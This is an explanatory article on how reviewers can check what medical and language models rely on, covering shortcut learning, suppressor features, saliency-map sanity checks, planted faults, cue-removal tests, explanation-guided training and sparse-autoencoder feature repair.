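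Other researchers have found weaker signals. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached an AUC of only 0.66 on the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues attribute this lower score to a different training procedure. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examines ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately, even at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The results suggest that these models inferred race from known differences between the groups. X-rays may contain something that ultrasound doesn't, or Gichoya and colleagues may have missed a combination of ordinary differences, a possibility they acknowledge.

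### Beer, beans and knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose traits that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They trained neural networks on X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study of arthritis, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, which are far below the figures for race but clearly better than guessing.

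Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, stresses that the predictions have no medical basis. Healthcare in Europe reports that the networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, and that differences in equipment and clinical site were among the likely sources of information. For instance, a clinic with its own machine may also serve a region where people eat more beans. The researchers tried to remove such differences from the images but had only marginal success.

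The networks may also have used properties of the patients. A knee X-ray contains information about sex, age and weight, and men and women differ in how much beer they drink on average. This would help explain the beer result, but the networks would still not have detected any effect of beer on the knee.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the saliency maps spurious. Nobody would believe a heatmap that supposedly showed refried beans in a knee. But if the same networks had predicted arthritis by recognising the clinic, a heatmap centred on the joint would have looked reasonable. Users have trusted a model more after seeing explanations that named only features correlated with the ones it used. Abgrall and colleagues warn that clinicians may have unwarranted confidence in models presented as explainable.

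### A feature that only removes noise

A model can also need a feature that has nothing to do with the target. Suppose that a measurement *x*<sub>1</sub> contains the signal a model should predict plus some noise, and that a second measurement *x*<sub>2</sub> contains only the noise:

- signal → *x*<sub>1</sub>
- noise → *x*<sub>1</sub>
- noise → *x*<sub>2</sub>

| Signal | *x*<sub>2</sub> (noise) | *x*<sub>1</sub> (signal + noise) | *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> |
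|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

In this table, *x*<sub>2</sub> takes the same values whether the signal is 1 or 0, so it can't predict the signal alone. *x*<sub>1</sub> alone is also unreliable, since it is higher in the second row, where the signal is 0, than in the third, where the signal is 1. But *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> gives the correct signal in every row. The best model therefore gives *x*<sub>2</sub> as much weight as *x*<sub>1</sub>, with the opposite sign. A feature like *x*<sub>2</sub> is called a *suppressor*.

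The noise doesn't have to be identical in the two measurements. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, use an example in which the signal is either 1 or −1. Both measurements contain random noise, with standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, and the noise in one has a correlation of *c* with the noise in the other. The weights of the best linear model then have the ratio

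$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With the variances they use (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is about −1.01, so the useless feature gets slightly more weight than the useful one. This weight is justified, because the model classifies 97% of cases correctly with *x*<sub>2</sub> and only 87% without it.

Haufe and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, the model has to take age into account to judge whether a reading is high. Say that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that the risk depends on how far the reading is above normal:

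$$\text{score} = \text{blood pressure} - 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{age}$$

A blood pressure reading of 140 gives a 40-year-old a score of 20 and an 80-year-old a score of 0. If the average patient is 60 and has a blood pressure of 130, SHAP gives the 80-year-old's age a contribution of −10. A physician who sees that old age counts as evidence against the disease might think the model has repeated the asthma mistake, although this model is correct.

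### Does the model rely on a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues argue that users misread attribution scores by assuming that an important feature must be related to the target. LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and plain gradients can all give a suppressor a high score. Experts often won't expect suppressors, so they can't validate a model just by comparing the scores with what they know. For example, a high score for gender might mean that a model discriminates, or that it removes the effect of gender from another measurement.

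Choosing a simpler model doesn't solve the problem, because even in a formula with only two weights, one of them is on the suppressor. Some methods, such as PatternAttribution, correctly give *x*<sub>2</sub> a score of zero in the linear examples. But according to Haufe and colleagues, such methods either don't work for non-linear models or have done poorly in tests with non-linear data.

They even question whether it makes sense to say a model "uses" such a feature. In the table above, the model's output always equals the signal, so knowing *x*<sub>2</sub> doesn't help predict the output.

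The model does rely on *x*<sub>2</sub> in the ordinary sense, because changing *x*<sub>2</sub> while leaving *x*<sub>1</sub> alone changes the output. Haufe and colleagues themselves point out that removing or altering *x*<sub>2</sub> inevitably makes the model less accurate. Clark and colleagues write that the best models *must* use suppressors, as their networks with balanced training may have done with the watermark. An explanation that gave *x*<sub>2</sub> a score of zero would leave out half of the formula. It would also break a rule that Sundararajan and colleagues set for attribution methods: if two inputs differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must have a nonzero score.

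Haufe and colleagues object that nobody can change *x*<sub>2</sub> alone in the real world, because the noise also affects *x*<sub>1</sub>. When a patient gets ten years older, normal blood pressure rises by 5 and the model subtracts 5 more, so the score stays the same. This is a good reason not to treat suppressors as targets for intervention.

However, the measurements can change even if the patients don't. Suppose a clinic buys a monitor that converts every reading to what it would be at age 40. An 80-year-old whose true reading is 160 is 20 above normal, but the monitor shows 140. The model then subtracts the effect of age again, gets 0 and misses the disease. A reviewer who knew that the model relied on age could have predicted this problem, but an explanation that hid this suppressor would have made that harder.

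The reply is therefore right about what the model does, and a faithful explanation of this model includes age. Haufe and colleagues are also right about what a reviewer can conclude from age's score. The score is not evidence that age protects people from the disease, so the reviewer should ask whether age helps the model interpret another feature.

### Approved faults and rejected discoveries

A hidden variable can lead a reviewer to accept an expected feature that conceals a fault. Reviewers would expect a pneumonia model to use age, but in Caruana and colleagues' model the risk rises abruptly at 67 and again at 86, which a reviewer would miss if they saw only "age" at the top of a list of features. The researchers suggest that retirement may have affected people's insurance and how early they sought care, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump could also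 be an accident of the data. If the doctors' behaviour is the cause, the model has learned how hospitals treat very old people as well as how ill they are, and a hospital that used it to allocate care could repeat the same pattern.

A reviewer can also make the opposite error and reject a surprising feature that is sound. If the physician removed age from the blood pressure model, she would probably think she had made the model safer, when in fact its predictions would be worse.

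She might also reject something that doctors don't know yet. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions that neural networks can use knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel, a previously unknown association that could help to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. Networks have also predicted blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. A reviewer who trusted only familiar signs of disease might dismiss the pain result along with the result about refried beans, since both come from patterns in knee X-rays that no radiologist had described.

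## How can a reviewer's expectation be turned into a test that can fail?

A radiologist who expects a pneumonia model to use the lungs can find support in almost any set of heatmaps if she decides which ones count after seeing them. Her expectation becomes a test only if she says beforehand which result would prove her wrong. For example, she might write down that at least 80% of the highlighting will lie inside the lungs in at least 90 of 100 randomly chosen cases. If only 78 cases reach 80%, the model fails the test, even if the heatmaps look reasonable.

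A written prediction stops the reviewer from reinterpreting unclear heatmaps. It doesn't help if the heatmaps misdescribe the model, or if the model has a fault she didn't think of. To catch those errors, she needs controls, experiments on the model itself and data from other places. Developers can also train a model to produce the explanation she expects, but this can make her check less informative.

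### Writing the expectation as a rule

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, propose a procedure for scoring an expectation. Their example is a clinician who sees heatmaps highlighting fat in the liver and assumes the model has learned to recognise fatty liver.

The reviewer writes her expectation in the form "if A, then B", where A describes the cases it applies to and B describes the explanation she expects. For a model that sorts road scenes into safe and dangerous, A could be "the picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing" and B could be "the crossing receives at least 80% of the total attribution". Someone has to outline the crossings so that software can check B without anyone judging the heatmaps by eye.

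The simplest score is the share of applicable cases in which B holds. Cinà and colleagues take it from Zhou and colleagues (2022), whose ExSum framework scores rules about single words, such as "positive adjectives get positive scores". Two of its measures are

$$\text{coverage} = P(A) \qquad \text{validity} = P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose a set of film reviews contains 10,000 words, 400 of them are positive adjectives, and 360 of these get a positive score. The rule that positive adjectives get positive scores then has a coverage of 4% and a validity of 90%. That validity would mean little if 88% of all words got a positive score. The low coverage also matters, because the rule doesn't describe how the other 96% of the words are scored.

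Validity depends on a sharp cut-off. An explanation that gives the zebra crossing 79% of the attribution fails, while 81% and 99% both pass. Cinà and colleagues therefore add two scores based on the distance between explanations. The software picks a reference case that satisfies the rule and measures how far every other explanation is from that case's explanation. The *median distance* is small if the explanations are alike. The *AUC* is the probability that a random case that satisfies the rule is closer to the reference than a random one that doesn't.

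They tried this on invented data. Each case has two ordinary numbers, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and a switch *x*<sub>3</sub> that is either 0 or 1. The correct answer is "yes" if

$$x_1x_3 - (1-x_3)\,x_1 + x_2 > 0$$

When the switch is 1, this reduces to *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, so a high *x*<sub>1</sub> favours "yes". When the switch is 0, it reduces to −*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, so a low *x*<sub>1</sub> favours "yes". A random forest, which combines many decision trees, learned to separate the two answers perfectly. The tested rule was that if *x*<sub>1</sub> is below 0 and *x*<sub>3</sub> is 0, the SHAP value of *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive.

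The AUC was 0.99, but the median distance was 0.20, and some explanations were very far from the reference. This was because the distance included *x*<sub>2</sub>, which isn't in the rule. For example, if the reference has SHAP values of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, and another case has 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, they are 0.21 apart. Without the second value, which is for *x*<sub>2</sub>, they are only 0.05 apart. When Cinà and colleagues left *x*<sub>2</sub> out, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC to 0.92, and they concluded that the explanations matched the rule.

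Leaving out *x*<sub>2</sub> makes sense, but the lower distance is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing a term can never increase this type of distance, so the median could only fall or stay the same. Changing the measure after seeing a disappointing result also restores some of the freedom to adjust the test, which the procedure is meant to remove. A reviewer could avoid this by using half of the cases to choose the distance and reporting the scores for the other half.

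### Opposite rules with equally good scores

Cinà and colleagues also tested a neural network on computer-generated pictures of squares and rectangles. Each picture contained one red shape, which the network had to classify as big or small compared with the others. The correct answer depended only on the red shape, the biggest shape and the smallest shape. The network was right 91.5% of the time.

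Cinà and colleagues tested several rules about the red shape's share of the attribution. One was that the shape receives at least 10% when the prediction is correct, and another was that it receives less than 5% in the same case. These two rules contradict each other, yet both got a high AUC and a small median distance, and the researchers write that all the rules matched well.

A high AUC is almost guaranteed here, because the rule and the distance use the same number. If the reference picture has 2% of its attribution on the red shape, every picture that satisfies the "less than 5%" rule is less than 3 points from the reference, and every other picture is at least 3 points away. The AUC is then 1 whatever the network has learned. A reviewer who wants a test that can fail should therefore set a pass mark for validity, and use the other scores only to see how much the explanations vary.

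The typical distance was about 6 points even when the reference put less than 5% of the attribution on the red shape, so the red shape's share must have been small in most pictures. When Cinà and colleagues also counted the biggest and smallest shapes, the three together still tended to receive less than half of the attribution. They conclude that the network relied on spurious correlations.

This suspicion is reasonable, but the scores don't prove it. The software added up absolute values over all pixels, so faint noise across a large background can outweigh strong scores on three small shapes. The researchers could have tested this by moving or recolouring the other shapes and seeing whether the answers changed. They acknowledge that the procedure works only if the explanations are reasonably faithful.

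### Heatmaps from a network that has learned nothing

A developer can test whether an explanation depends on the model at all by comparing it with one from a network with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Guided Backprop failed the test because it kept outlining the bird even with random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, also failed.

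Integrated Gradients maps still resembled the originals after several layers had been randomised. But when Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Randomisation had changed whether pixels counted for or against the answer much more than it had changed which pixels had large scores. A heatmap that shows only absolute values hides this change.

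A reviewer can take the same test herself. For each of 20 cases, the developers show her a heatmap from the real model and one from a randomised copy, in random order, and she picks the real one. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If she gets fewer than 15 right, her approval of a heatmap is poor evidence about the model.

Networks trained on shuffled labels can serve as a second control. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, such networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. A radiologist who approves heatmaps from such a network can't be responding to any real connection it has learned between X-rays and diagnoses.

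These controls catch explanations that don't depend on the model or on what it learned from the labels. An explanation that passes can still fail to distinguish a sound model from one that relies on a shortcut, because both models learned from the labels.

### Faulty models among the real ones

To measure whether reviewers can make that distinction, developers can plant a known shortcut in some copies of a model, as in the experiments with tagged X-rays. After confirming that these copies rely on the shortcut, they mix them with normal ones. The reviewers don't know which copies are faulty, how many there are or what the fault is.

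This gives the rates at which the reviewer passes faulty and normal copies, which together determine how informative her approval is. Suppose she examines 20 of each and rejects 6 faulty copies and 5 normal ones. She catches 30% of the faults but also rejects 25% of the normal copies, so her verdicts barely distinguish the two. The 30% estimate is also rough, because 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from 12% to 54%. Even a reviewer who catches all 20 could be missing up to 14% of such faults.

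Reviewers who know that planted faults exist will probably look harder than usual, so the results may overstate how well they normally find faults. A reviewer who can spot a model's reliance on a text tag may not notice that it relies on age or the image's overall brightness, so the developers should plant several kinds of shortcuts, including some that have no particular location in the image.

Planted faults can also test a scoring procedure. Cinà and colleagues trained two language models to find answers in short texts. One learned from texts that always had the answer in the first sentence, so it learned to look there. The other learned from texts with answers spread evenly. In the biased model, the first sentence consistently received around half of the attribution, compared with about 10% in most cases for the unbiased one. The researchers could therefore tell the models apart by their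 scores, but only because they had chosen to measure the first sentence.

### Changing the feature and watching the output

The direct way to test whether a model relies on a feature is to change that feature and see whether the answer changes. But deleting a word from a text may also change the text's meaning, in which case the model *should* answer differently. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated procedure that deals with this problem and doesn't need a person to suggest the features.

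They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to compare sentences. Given a pair such as "A man is playing the guitar" and "A man is making music", the model has to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Such models are known to take shortcuts, often predicting "follows" if the sentences share many words and "contradicts" if the second contains a negation.

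A large language model read training examples in batches, without the correct labels, and suggested surface patterns as possible cues. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. It produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after the software merged duplicates and removed faulty code. The software then kept only patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selected the top ten.

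**Screening.** These ten cues predict the labels, but the model may not use them. To find out, the software looked at examples where the cue is present and the correct label disagrees with it, such as a second sentence that contains "not" but doesn't contradict the first. If *b* = 1 means that the cue is present, *y* is the correct label, *ŷ* the model's answer and *k* the label that the cue suggests, the rate of interest is

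$$r = P(\hat y = k \mid b = 1,\ y \neq k)$$

A model that relies on negation will wrongly answer "contradicts" more often in these examples than in examples without negation. All ten cues passed this screening on both models.

Extra mistakes could still come from something that tends to accompany the cue, so a language model rewrote sentences to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The code that detects the cue confirmed that it was gone, and a second language model, from another developer, checked the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as exploited if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

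The procedure confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows half of the cues. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the cue. The changes in probability appear to be for BERT.

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
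| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

A reviewer who had looked only at the odds ratios would have worried most about the last cue. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing ordinary negation. Ravuru and Srivastava use this cue to show that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a strong pattern in the data, but the test may have had too few examples to confirm the effect, because the cue appears in only 1% of contradictions.

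They also ran the procedure on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. It found patterns that predicted the label well, such as "excellent" and "terrible", but none of the 13 that it could test had a significant effect. They consider this the correct result, because the model should recognise such words. The model can still use these words without showing an effect, because replacing "excellent" with another word of praise leaves the review positive, so the model's answer need not change.

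A confirmed cue isn't necessarily a fault. In a model that detects toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the biggest effect, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Relying on insults isn't an obvious mistake for such a model. Removing words for religious or ethnic groups also changed the probability by over 40 points, which is more worrying. The software can't tell which cues are faults, so someone who knows the subject still has to judge the list.

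The edits aren't perfect either. In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct label. The software removed co-occurring cues together, so the measured drop could exaggerate the effect of each one. The procedure can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style.

### Data from a new site

A reviewer can detect a shortcut from the error rate even if nobody has thought of that shortcut. A model that recognises the hospital instead of the disease will do badly at a new hospital, and the reviewer needs only the correct diagnoses from that hospital to see that something is wrong.

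Delzer and Bender (2026) created a similar situation in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used microscope images from two hospitals, one with a pinker tint and the other more purple. In the training images, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the breast cancer samples came from the other. The model scored 99.0% on validation images with the same imbalance, but only 55.3% when both hospitals contributed equal numbers of healthy and cancerous samples. A model that recognised only the hospital would score 98% on the imbalanced images and 50% on the balanced ones.

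This test rebalanced data from the same two hospitals after the researchers had deliberately unbalanced it, so a drop at a real new site would probably be smaller. It still shows that an ordinary validation set can hide a shortcut almost completely. The same applies to text. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that share many words, although the second sentence often doesn't follow from the first. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT model scored about 52% on it, hardly better than guessing. But building HANS required already knowing about the word-overlap shortcut, whereas a new hospital can break a shortcut by accident.

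Testing at a new site won't reveal a shortcut that also works there. If the other hospital also sends its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, the model that predicts lower risk for patients with asthma will look just as accurate there. A shortcut that depends on the type of X-ray machine may also go unnoticed if both hospitals use the same type.

Average accuracy can hide a fault that affects few people. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients, but at the new hospital it is right for only half of a group that makes up 5% of patients. Its overall accuracy falls to 88%. With 400 patients, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the reviewer couldn't tell this drop from chance. The reviewer would have to measure accuracy for that group separately.

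A large drop doesn't identify the cause either. The new hospital may have sicker patients, blurrier images or doctors who define the disease differently. The reviewer can use the errors to form a suspicion, such as that the model relies on the pink tint, and then ask the developers to change the tint in some images and run the model again.

### Training the model to give the expected explanation

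If a model's explanations highlight the wrong features, its developers can train it to highlight the right ones. In general, *explanation-guided learning* minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{mismatch between the explanation and a human's markings}$$

where λ determines how much the explanation counts. Ross and colleagues (2017) proposed an early version in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the features that the model should not use, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. Apart from a standard term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one case is

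$$-\log p_y + \lambda \sum_d \Bigl(A_d\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k\Bigr)^2$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for category *k*, *y* is the correct category, and *A<sub>d</sub>* is 1 if the person has marked feature *d* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards a correct answer. The second grows if a tiny change in a feature marked irrelevant would change the model's probabilities.

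A model can have zero loss from this penalty and still rely on the forbidden feature. Suppose a hospital's tag is absent (0) or present (1), and the model predicts a 10% risk of pneumonia for any value below 0.5 and a 90% risk for any value above it. A tiny change at 0 or 1 doesn't change the prediction, so the penalty is zero. But removing the tag lowers the predicted risk from 90% to 10%.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether such training changes what a model uses or only how its explanations look. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs, added one of three shortcuts (a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background or a tint over the whole picture), and trained networks to recognise the clothes. In training, the shortcut matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures. In the main test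 the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

Two of their training methods act on the explanation. One, a close relative of Ross and colleagues' penalty, discourages attribution outside the clothing, and the other pulls the heatmap towards the clothing's outline. A different method also uses the outline, but to change the training data. It gives the network extra pictures in which only the clothing is visible, on a plain background. These were the main results for a network that they trained from scratch:

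| Training method | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Share of heatmap on the clothing | Fidelity of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain the explanation | Up to 1.6 points higher on average | Up to 14 points higher on average | Higher in some cases, mainly for gradient-based methods |
| Add pictures of the clothing alone | Up to 4.8 points higher on average | Modest gains | Often lower |

To measure a heatmap's faithfulness, the software altered the highest-scoring parts of a picture first, then started again with the lowest-scoring parts. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's answer changes much sooner in the first run.

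Constraining the explanation therefore improved the heatmaps far more than it improved the network. Dembinsky and colleagues had chosen the λ that gave the best accuracy with random shortcuts, so even the gain of 1.6 points may be an overestimate. The extra pictures worked better because they removed the shortcut during training. They helped most with the coloured square and strongly misleading backgrounds, and much less with the tint, which also covers the clothing.

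Fidelity didn't follow either of the other measures. In one case, the researchers combined all their training methods on pictures where the coloured square matched the clothing 95% of the time. Accuracy improved, the network relied more on the clothing, and the heatmaps moved towards the clothing, but their fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour did. The original network's heatmaps could be highly faithful because they marked the square, so high fidelity doesn't mean a model is sound.

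These pictures were artificial. Dembinsky and colleagues don't reject explanation-guided learning altogether. They think a target explanation can be useful if it has a physical basis, as in a model for finding cracks in materials, where the target came from the stress around the crack.

If training makes faulty models produce sensible heatmaps as often as sound ones do, a sensible heatmap is no longer evidence that a model is sound. In the earlier example with ten heatmaps, each sensible one multiplied the odds of a sound model by 1.5. After such training, it would leave the odds unchanged. The reviewer should ask whether the developers trained the model on explanations, and which type they used. In the experiment, the improvement was weaker with occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which the training had not targeted, so these would be better choices for the review. Changing the suspected shortcut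 directly would be better still.

### Repairing a model that has failed

Delzer and Bender compared five ways to remove a known shortcut from a trained image model. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small balanced set of pictures. Group DRO gives more weight to the group of pictures the model handles worst. P-ClArC finds the direction in a hidden layer that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it, while RR-ClArC penalises the model for sensitivity to that direction. CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) generates altered pictures that change the model's answer. An expert corrects the labels, and the model learns from the pictures that should not have changed its answer.

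They divided the test pictures into four groups by correct answer and whether the shortcut was present, then averaged the four groups' accuracies. These are the results for four of their nine sets of pictures. In the "mild" version of the tissue images, the hospital was a misleading cue for only one of the two diagnoses.

| Pictures | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
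| Computer-generated squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Tissue from two hospitals | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Tissue, mild version | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD was best on six of the nine sets but made no difference on the mild tissue images. A second model, trained on balanced data, stood in for the human expert, so CFKD benefited from information that the other methods didn't have. A real expert might not label the altered pictures as reliably. Bender also led the earlier work that introduced CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

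DFR was at a disadvantage because the researchers gave it no new pictures. On most sets it had only 32 pictures for retraining, and the model usually already classified all of them correctly, so there was almost nothing to learn from them.

All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy. They knew what the shortcut was but still could not get usable labels on four of the nine sets. On one set that did produce labels, only 20% of the pictures SpRAy placed in one of the rare groups belonged there. In some of the tissue images, a black bar at the edge stood out more than the tint, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar.

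It was also hard to tell which version of a repaired model was best. For all but the follicle images, the validation set had only two pictures of each rare group, such as cancer samples from the hospital whose samples were mostly healthy. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky guess can decide which version the developers choose. Estimating it to within 10 points would take up to about 100 pictures of the group, and in medicine those may not exist.

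## Can people check what a large language model relies on in the same way?

A large language model writes its answer piece by piece, using everything it has read and written so far, so a ranked list of input words explains little about a long answer. Reviewers can instead look at patterns that researchers have found and labelled inside the network, or read the reasons the model gives for its answer. Labels and written reasons are easier to read than a heatmap, but a reviewer can still accept them just because they sound right.

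### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called the layer's *activity*, for every word the model processes. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because it is part of many different patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few features from a very large collection.

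Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers each produce 512 numbers per word. Each autoencoder learned 32,768 features, 64 times as many. A feature is a fixed direction *v*, and the autoencoder calculates a strength *f* for every feature at every word:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the activity, *b* is a constant and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. If *x̂* is the copy without ε, training makes this total as small as possible over about two billion words and word fragments:

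$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises one that uses many strong features. Suppose the activity were only two numbers, (1.6, 0.8), and the available directions were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could combine (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths of 1.6 and 0.8, or (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) with strengths of 1 and 1. Both copies are perfect, but the strengths add up to 2.4 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so training favours using (0.6, 0.8).

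This training doesn't require a feature to mean anything to people, so someone has to label it afterwards, usually by collecting the texts where it is most active and looking for what they have in common. If a feature is most active on "she", "her" and "actress", the label might be "female person". Marks and colleagues also checked which words Pythia-70M became more or less likely to produce when they switched a feature off. Online workers rated the features as significantly easier to interpret than single neurons.

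### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used such features in a method they call SHIFT to repair a classifier that had learned a shortcut. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In training, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could be right every time by recognising gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

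They first had to find the features that the classifier relied on. If *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability it gives to the correct profession, the effect of feature *i* is

$$\text{effect}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m = -\log p_y$$

For example, if switching the feature off lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is about 0.4. The 19 autoencoders had over 600,000 features in total, too many to switch off one at a time. Software instead estimated the effects with a method based on Integrated Gradients and kept the 67 features above a threshold. The researchers examined all 67, judged 55 irrelevant to the task, such as features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies, and set those to zero.

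The table shows test-set results in percent. The gender column gives the share of answers that match the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier no longer uses gender. The last column gives the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier did worst on.

| Version of the classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
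| The same, then retrained on the original biographies | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed with the help of gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with the test set's gender labels, and better for the worst-performing group. This is good evidence that people can use labelled features to remove a shortcut. It doesn't depend on trusting the feature labels, because the balanced biographies independently tested whether the shortcut was gone. The researchers also tried to judge single neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

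The SHIFT experiment is weaker evidence that people could find a fault they don't expect. Marks and colleagues planted the gender shortcut themselves and then judged the features, so the review wasn't blinded, although they write that SHIFT doesn't require people to know the unintended signal in advance. Gender is also an easy case, because everyone agrees that it shouldn't decide whether a model classifies someone as a professor. A reviewer of the blood pressure model might have switched off age for the same kind of reason and made the predictions worse.

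SHIFT is meant for use when nobody has balanced data. A reviewer then couldn't run the test that made this experiment convincing, so she would have to rely only on her judgement of the labels.

### Where expectations influence the labels

The researchers looked at about one feature in 10,000. Choosing features by their estimated effects is better than relying on a reviewer's hunch, but many small effects can add up, as they did with the ten copies of the kidney test. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activity, and no label covers this part.

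Even a feature that the reviewer examines can fit several labels. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a pattern that is active whenever a text mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It could stand for Texas, these three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Similarly, if a feature is most active in texts about female nurses, one reviewer might label it "nurse" and keep it, while another who suspects a gender shortcut might label it "woman" and remove it.

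People commonly test a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts. As Šekrst and Geld point out, this test can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it, and the second kind may fail when the data change. In the original biographies, the labels "nurse" and "woman" would predict equally well.

Later researchers have automated the human part of SHIFT. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a version where a language model judges the features. In another version, software trains a simple classifier to recognise gender and removes the features that contribute most to it. This works only if someone already suspects that the model relies on gender. *SAEBench* (2025) uses this kind of selection to compare autoencoders, and reports that both people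 and language models found the selected features interpretable and well matched to the concept. Their agreement makes the labels more plausible, but accuracy after the features are removed is stronger evidence, because it could have shown that the wrong ones had been chosen. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the test, comparing its method with SHIFT on the same two kinds of biography sets.

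Researchers can also test a label directly on the model. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. But such an analysis takes a lot of human work for every question.

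### Reasons the model writes itself

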